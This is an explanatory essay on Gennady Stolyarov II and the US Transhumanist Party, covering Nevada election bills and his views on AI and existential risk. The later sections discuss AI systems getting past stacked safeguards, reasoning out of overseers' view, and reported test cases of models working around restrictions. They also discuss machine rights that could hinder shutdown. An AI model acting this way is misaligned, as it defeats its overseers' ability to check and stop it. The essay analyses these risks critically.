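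The USTP urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to reject the bill and told Colborne about it, which prompted his column. Anastasia Synn, a magician with more than a dozen implants, testified against it. In May Stolyarov, Synn and another activist set up tables in the legislature building to explain the technology to legislators, staff and lobbyists. Legislators then narrowed the bill to cover only forced implants.

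Stolyarov credits the party with this change. The party deserves some of the credit, but public defenders had already objected in the Assembly, and two senators challenged Daly at the Senate committee's first hearing.

In September 2021 Stolyarov backed a proposal for "Innovation Zones", which would have let a technology company set up a local government with the powers of a county. The first was to be in Storey County, east of Reno. He argued that it would ease the housing shortage and let residents try out electronic voting on detailed policy questions. His Nevada platform promises to limit the influence of politically connected interests, and a town governed by its developer fits badly with that promise. Stolyarov replied to such worries that any organisation meeting the criteria could set up a zone. The company behind the plan dropped it the following month.

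### Senate Bill 292

Earlier that year Stolyarov had opposed Senate Bill 292, which made it harder for new parties to reach the ballot. As first written, the bill raised the petition requirement from 1% to 2%, required equal numbers of signatures from each of the state's petition districts, and moved the deadline from the third Friday in June to about 1 June. It also added a straight-ticket option, which would have let people vote for all of one party's candidates with a single mark.

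Roberta Lange, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, complained that minor-party candidates paid the same filing fee as she did but did not have to run a campaign. She said in The Nevada Independent's *Permanent expanded mail-in voting, straight ticket ballots draw partisan fire in Legislature* (2021) that the bill would make them "a little more legitimate". She later told an Assembly committee that the signature rule matched the one for ballot initiatives and that the earlier deadline would give courts time to settle disputes before ballots went to print.

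Stolyarov called the 2% threshold "essentially unattainable". The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Legislative Operations and Elections* (2021) also record his complaint that the legislature's website no longer showed the public individual comments on bills.

He testified again on 25 May, as a private citizen rather than for his employer, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Legislative Operations* (2021). He said that no party had qualified by petition since 2011 and that a federal court had struck down a 10 June deadline in 1992. He warned that a major party could challenge a petition if the district totals differed by even one signature. He also argued that the bill would deepen the split between two hostile blocs, and that minor parties could help to bridge it.

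Legislators removed the straight-ticket option and left the threshold at 1%, but they kept the district rule and the earlier deadline. The bill passed the Senate 12 to 9 and the Assembly 26 to 16 (LegiScan, *NV SB292*, 2021), and the governor signed it on 3 June. Ballot Access News, an election-law newsletter, suspected that Democrats wanted to keep the Green Party off future ballots.

Stolyarov's warning about a single signature does not seem to fit the final law, which requires the secretary of state to calculate how many signatures a party needs from each district. If a party needs 12,000 signatures from four districts, it must collect 3,000 in each. Extra signatures in one district should do no harm, but they cannot make up for a shortage in another, so a party with 20,000 signatures would still fail if it had only 2,900 from one of the districts.

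This is difficult and expensive, but possible. In 2024 the Green Party collected enough valid signatures, but the Nevada Supreme Court removed it from the ballot because its petition used the wrong sworn statement.

### Question 3

Stolyarov called Question 3 the most important ballot measure in Nevada's political history. It would have let every voter take part in a single primary for Congress, the legislature and the main state offices. The top five candidates would have gone on to the general election, where voters could rank them.

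He argued that the measure would weaken the two main parties' hold on the state. More Nevadans were independent than belonged to either party, but independents could not vote in the primaries that decided many local races. Ranking candidates would also let people support their favorite without helping the one they feared most. Both main parties opposed the measure, which he took as a sign that it threatened their power.

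According to Stolyarov, opponents said ranking would confuse voters, force them to rank candidates they disliked and violate "one person, one vote." He replied that people know how to put options in order, that the amendment let them rank as many or as few candidates as they wished, and that everyone would still cast one ballot.

He was right about what the amendment said, but incomplete rankings can affect the result. If B's two supporters in the earlier example had ranked only B, they would have had the same rights as everyone else, but their ballots would not have counted after B was eliminated. A would then have beaten C by four votes to three.

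The measure would have let candidates from parties not qualified for the ballot, such as Stolyarov's, enter the open primary, but parties already on the ballot, such as the Libertarians, would have lost their guaranteed place in the general election.

Voters approved Question 3 in 2022 with 52.94% of the vote, but an amendment proposed by petition must pass twice, and they rejected it in November 2024 by about 53% to 47%. Independents still could not vote in the state's primaries in May 2025, when the Assembly's speaker introduced a bill to let them, according to IVN's *Nevada Speaker Says It's Time to Give the State's Largest Voting Bloc* (2025).

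### How outsiders have judged the party

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, welcomed the emphasis that the party's Transhumanist Bill of Rights places on morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body. But in a 2017 magazine article about Istvan's campaign, he argued that the party was too hostile to the Department of Defense, which could be an ally in enhancing humans and reducing existential risk. In *U.S. Transhumanist Party Discussed*, Stolyarov (2017) drew members' attention to the article and its criticism of the party.

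In a 2018 paper on transhumanist parties, Krisztian Szabados considered the USTP a successful niche party, one that focuses on a few issues the main parties neglect. Its election results do not support that, but the change to the microchip bill a year later was the kind of success a niche party can have.

The party has affiliates in 13 states and the District of Columbia but no seats in Congress or any state legislature. In early 2026 Stolyarov was still hosting its weekly online discussions.

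## What do his videos, salons and essays say about AI and existential risk?

Stolyarov calls these weekly discussions Virtual Enlightenment Salons. The first Enlightenment Salons took place in person in 2018, and he later moved them online, where the party streams them on YouTube.

Stolyarov also regularly made videos about life extension, politics and philosophy, as Danaylov (2018) noted in *Transhumanist Party Chairman Gennady Stolyarov II*. The Rational Argumentator (2019) lists recordings of his conference appearances and his September 2018 interview with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicts that the Singularity, a leap in technology driven by greater-than-human intelligence, will arrive by 2045. Stolyarov also makes videos of his own music, including a stern piano march accompanied by paintings of the American War of Independence.

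A salon usually begins at 1 p.m. Pacific time on a Sunday and lasts one to three hours. Stolyarov and a few party officers talk with a guest and take questions from viewers. The salons are modeled on the 18th-century Enlightenment, according to the podcast edition, KGRA Digital Broadcasting's *Transhumanist Party Enlightenment Salon*. Some salons have no guest. In February and March 2026, for example, Stolyarov read aloud two essays by the biologist Julian Huxley, a paper on mouse lifespans, and part of a work by the Marquis de Condorcet, who was writing about indefinite life extension in 1794.

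Most guests work on longevity. Aubrey de Grey appears often, as does David Wood, a British futurist who has been executive director of de Grey's foundation. The economist Robin Hanson returned in November 2025 to discuss whether a shared goal, such as radical life extension, could keep a civilisation from declining. The guests listed for February and March 2026 included Michael Fossel, a doctor who traces ageing to the shortening of chromosome ends, and Pete Karas, a Green Party candidate in Wisconsin who wanted the party's endorsement (U.S. Transhumanist Party, 2026).

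Most of the 2023 salons had fewer than 100 views each on Rumble, a smaller video site where the party posts copies of the recordings, but those counts don't include views on YouTube.

### Guests on artificial general intelligence

On 7 February 2021 the U.S. Transhumanist Party held a debate on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. The speakers were David J. Kelley, an AI developer, and Connor Leahy, an AI researcher. Leahy went on to run Conjecture, an AI safety company, and in 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. After the debate, the party invited another AI researcher, Correy Kowall, to comment on it and on what AGI might become.

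In January 2024, eight guests who had contributed to a book on the "Economic Singularity" discussed how society should respond if machines put many people out of work. George Chanos, a former attorney general of Nevada, talked in February 2026 about the race between countries to build AGI and whether it would end in a "Second Enlightenment" or a dystopia. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on existential risk, has also been a guest.

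Stolyarov's guests disagree with one another, so he can't agree with all of them. Readers have to look to his writing for his own view.

### A Singularity that never came

Stolyarov's best-known remark on the subject is from 2014. *Transhumanist Children's Book Argues, "Death Is Wrong"* (destinyland, 2014), a post on the technology site Slashdot, quoted him as saying that his greatest fear was of reaching 2045 and wondering what had happened to the Singularity, not of technology "running out of control or posing existential risks to humankind".

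The quotation comes from his January 2014 essay for the IEET explaining why he wrote *Death is Wrong*. In it, he imagines himself in his late fifties, asking why the world still looks like 2013 "with only a few cosmetic differences". Young people in this future see him as a quixotic old man. They struggle to make a living in an economy strangled by regulation, which he blames on hostility to new technology. He and his fellow activists have lost their youth and are close to death.

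In context, the remark is about ageing rather than AI. Stolyarov ranked two fears but explained only one, and gave no reason to think that technology would stay under control. A person can reasonably worry more about a likely disappointment than about an unlikely catastrophe, but extinction would also end everyone's hopes of a long life, including Stolyarov's.

One Slashdot reader replied that stagnation had already arrived and that general AI had hardly progressed. AI has advanced enormously since 2014, but doctors still have no treatment that reverses ageing in people. So far, the stagnation Stolyarov feared has occurred in the treatment of ageing, the field he cares about most, but not in AI, which was supposed to bring about the Singularity. He has kept returning to the theme, and in Team Futurism's *Future of the Transhumanist Party* he discussed the investor Peter Thiel's view of technological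 stagnation.

### The year of the Great Filter

When Stolyarov writes about human extinction, he usually has nuclear war in mind. On December 31, 2019, he proposed ten resolutions for humanity in the 2020s, including halving the world's nuclear stockpiles and going a full year without war. The only one that involved AI was to put more partly self-driving cars on the roads.

In *2022: The Year of the Great Filter*, Stolyarov argued that the war in Ukraine had put humanity in more danger than ever before. The Great Filter is Hanson's term for whatever stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. It is one answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large, old universe. Stolyarov suggested that other civilisations may have destroyed themselves in similar crises.

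He was also hopeful. If humanity got through 2022, he wrote, it would never again face so much danger of its own making. His ten reasons included Vladimir Putin's supposedly failing health, a return to calm after the pandemic, and China's much smaller nuclear arsenal. He also expected climate change to be slow enough for people to manage, and new inventions to protect them from asteroids, supervolcanoes and any unforeseen effects of other inventions. Existential risk would then fall with every peaceful year.

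His political forecasts did not hold up well. He expected Putin's regime to wither by 2025 if the West did not try to overthrow it, but Putin was still in power and at war that year.

Stolyarov had already become less confident by September 2023. In his conference slides *What Needs to Happen to Save Civilization by 2025*, Stolyarov (2023) warned that "We are not out of the Great Filter yet." He dated its start to November 2019, when the pandemic began, and supposed that its midpoint was July 2022, 32 months later. Another 32 months gave him March 2025 as a possible end. The midpoint is a guess, and it fits awkwardly with his view that the danger peaked in October and November 2022. A November midpoint would have moved the end to late 2025.

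He also set conditions for getting out of the Great Filter, including a universal COVID vaccine or cure, a treatment for long COVID and a negotiated peace in Ukraine. These conditions had not been met by March 2025. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the party held a salon on where humanity now stood within the Great Filter.

Ladish ranks the dangers differently. He argued in a 2020 essay that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, because some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. If he is right, a nuclear war might kill billions of people and still be a smaller existential risk than Stolyarov believes.

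### Why he thinks AI is safer than the bomb

AI is the subject of the fifth of Stolyarov's ten reasons. He deals with it in three sentences, together with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI works in a much more sophisticated way than a nuclear weapon.
2. An AI disaster would therefore take a longer chain of events, with many more points at which people could step in and stop it.
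3. Future AI will be "smart", which will make it safer. Nuclear weapons are "dumb" as well as enormously destructive.
4. AI will therefore never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons.

The arithmetic behind the second step is sound. His 2023 slides contain an example from Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk. In October 2022 Tegmark put the chance of a Russian tactical nuclear strike at 30%, the chance of a forceful NATO response at 80%, and the chance of rapid escalation after that at 70%. Multiplying these gives a 16.8% chance that all three happen. If three more events also had to happen, each with a 50% chance, the risk would drop to 2.1%.

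But extra links help much less if one cause can defeat them all. Suppose six safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all six fail is one in a million. But a system clever enough to get past the first safeguard is probably clever enough to get past the others. If each of the other five then has a 90% chance of failing, the total risk is about 6%. Actuaries know this problem well, since a single flood can damage all thousand houses that an insurer covers on one flood plain.

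Danaylov and Stolyarov discussed the difference between a "soft take-off", in which AI goes from human ability to far beyond it over years, and a "hard take-off", in which this takes days or hours. A soft take-off would give people time to intervene at the points Stolyarov describes, but in a hard take-off they might not notice in time that they needed to.

Nuclear war can also be stopped at more points than his comparison suggests. He calls 15 November 2022 the most existentially dangerous day in history, because a stray Ukrainian missile killed two people in a Polish village and many commentators immediately blamed Russia. American officials investigated before acting, and the chain of events stopped there. Nuclear weapons are so dangerous because these chances to intervene run out within minutes after launch. A fast enough AI system would create the same difficulty.

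An intervention point also helps only if a person is there to intervene. According to Stolyarov, YouTube's algorithm removed a July 2021 salon in which the party had spoken in favour of vaccines, and an algorithm then rejected the party's appeal, most likely with no serious human involvement. A person could have stepped in at the appeal, but YouTube had apparently automated that too. Little was at stake in this case, but companies automate such decisions because human review is slow and expensive, and they will have the same reason to do so when the stakes are higher.

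The claim that smart technology is safer is true of some machines. A guided missile can abort its flight, and a chatbot can refuse to help a poisoner, while a bomb explodes for anyone who sets it off. But intelligence also makes a system better at reaching whatever goal it has, including a harmful one, and an intelligent system might find a way around its safeguards, which a bomb can't do.

Stolyarov wrote before ChatGPT came out, and his comparison was reasonable for the AI of early 2022, which could not have destroyed a city, but the word "never" is the weak point in his argument. By late 2026 the strongest models could solve many hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and reading that reasoning had been one of the main ways for people to check what models were doing. In tests, some models also worked around restrictions instead of stopping at them. Both findings count against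 the idea that more sophisticated systems are easier to interrupt, though neither means that AI is now as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### The question of a pause

In March 2023, six months before Stolyarov used Tegmark's estimate in his slides, Tegmark's institute published the letter that Leahy signed. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that they believed the companies were racing to build minds that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". Stolyarov's slides are entirely about threats to civilisation but do not mention AI.

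The companies largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). In October 2025 the institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement did not propose an end date. By contrast, the 2023 letter called for an actual pause, as the blogger Zvi pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In a survey of 2,000 American adults released with the statement, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI.

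In July 2026, a third group made a milder proposal, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. The group warned of systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause but did want the option of slowing down later.

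Neither Stolyarov nor his party is known to have supported or opposed any of these three proposals. The party discussed AI often in the months after the first letter. In May 2023 Stolyarov took part in an online town hall on AI. Its topics, according to the U.S. Transhumanist Party (2023), included how people could see AI "as an opportunity instead of a threat" and why it should stay open-source and widely available. Openness makes a pause harder to enforce, because once a company publishes a model, anyone with enough computers can go on developing it. That November Stolyarov moderated a debate on the future of technology in which Wood spoke about pausing AI. Neither event shows that Stolyarov opposes a pause, since the town hall dealt with AI in general and he was moderating the debate rather than arguing a side.

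Either side of the debate over AI risk could cite his platform for the Nevada Transhumanist Party. The party includes AI among the technologies it supports and calls for the greatest possible freedom to innovate. It considers the vast majority of technologies beneficial. Its examples of harmful ones are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mass surveillance and a type of airport body scanner. In 2018 the party added a section that encourages "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks, but says the best safeguard is to develop protective technologies responsibly.

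In the same platform, the party makes an exception for germs. It opposes deliberately creating new pathogens that might escape from a laboratory, even though such research could lead to vaccines. Supporters of a pause make much the same argument about AI. They want companies to show that they can contain a system before they build it, because it may be too late to find out afterwards. Stolyarov could reply that a virus is "dumb" and spreads by itself, while AI gives people more chances to step in. The 2023 signatories would disagree, since they doubted that even the systems' builders could control them.

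Life extension gives him another possible reason to oppose a pause, although he has not made this argument publicly. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could cure ageing, delaying the cure by six months would lead to at most about 30 million more deaths. But a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save, on average, 40 million of the world's 8 billion people. It would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, even without counting future generations. The disagreement is over whether a pause would lower the risk by that much, and someone who thinks AI poses almost no existential risk will say that it would not.

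Other transhumanists are divided on the existential risk from AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks the risk is low. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were among the first to study it seriously, also came out of the transhumanist movement, and Yudkowsky wants AI development to stop.

### Rights for machines that know they are aware

The U.S. Transhumanist Party wants more funding for research that reduces existential risk, and it listed AI among the dangers early on. In December 2015, Istvan stuck a one-page Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the wall of the US Capitol. Its fourth article called for every reasonable precaution against existential risks and named "rogue artificial intelligence" first, ahead of asteroids, plagues and war. Stolyarov gives that danger much less weight in his essay.

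Under his chairmanship, the members rewrote the bill twice by ranked vote. Version 3.0, from December 2018, has 43 articles and extends rights to machines. To qualify, an entity must reach the fifth of seven levels of sentience, at which it is "lucid", meaning aware of its own awareness. A dog presumably feels pain without reflecting on the feeling, while a person can do both, and a future AI might too.

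A machine that qualified would have the same rights as anyone else, because the first article prohibits discrimination based on "biological or non-biological origins". Another article bans slavery and involuntary servitude, and Stolyarov stressed in 2024 that it allows no exceptions. A company that owned a lucid AI and made it answer customers' emails would presumably break that ban.

It would be hard to tell which machines qualify. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can produce fluent sentences about its inner life whether or not it has one, so those sentences are poor evidence. The party has faced a small version of this problem because its membership is not limited to humans. Stolyarov wrote in 2024 that the party checks that "non-sentient bots" are not voting in its elections.

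Conservative critics attacked the bill before version 3.0 came out. Wesley Smith wrote in The American Spectator that it would cost too much and undermine the special status of human beings. Michael Cook, in MercatorNet's *Do transhumanists need a bill of rights?*, objected that some of the entities it covers do not exist and that no state has any interest in enforcing it. He also suspected that it would leave out babies and people with severe brain damage. The bill lists human beings among those it protects, but a threshold based on self-awareness makes the worry more serious, since a newborn is almost certainly not aware of its own awareness. Cook also misread a right to end "involuntary suffering" as a reference to euthanasia. Stolyarov explained that it came from the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use technology to abolish suffering.

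Rights for machines also complicate Stolyarov's argument that AI is safer than nuclear weapons. That argument depends on people being able to stop a system before it does harm, and the simplest way to stop one is to switch it off. If the system is lucid, switching it off permanently could amount to killing it. An exception for self-defence, like the one in criminal law, would cover an emergency. But the people running a powerful AI would often want to shut it down on suspicion, long before they could prove it was a threat.
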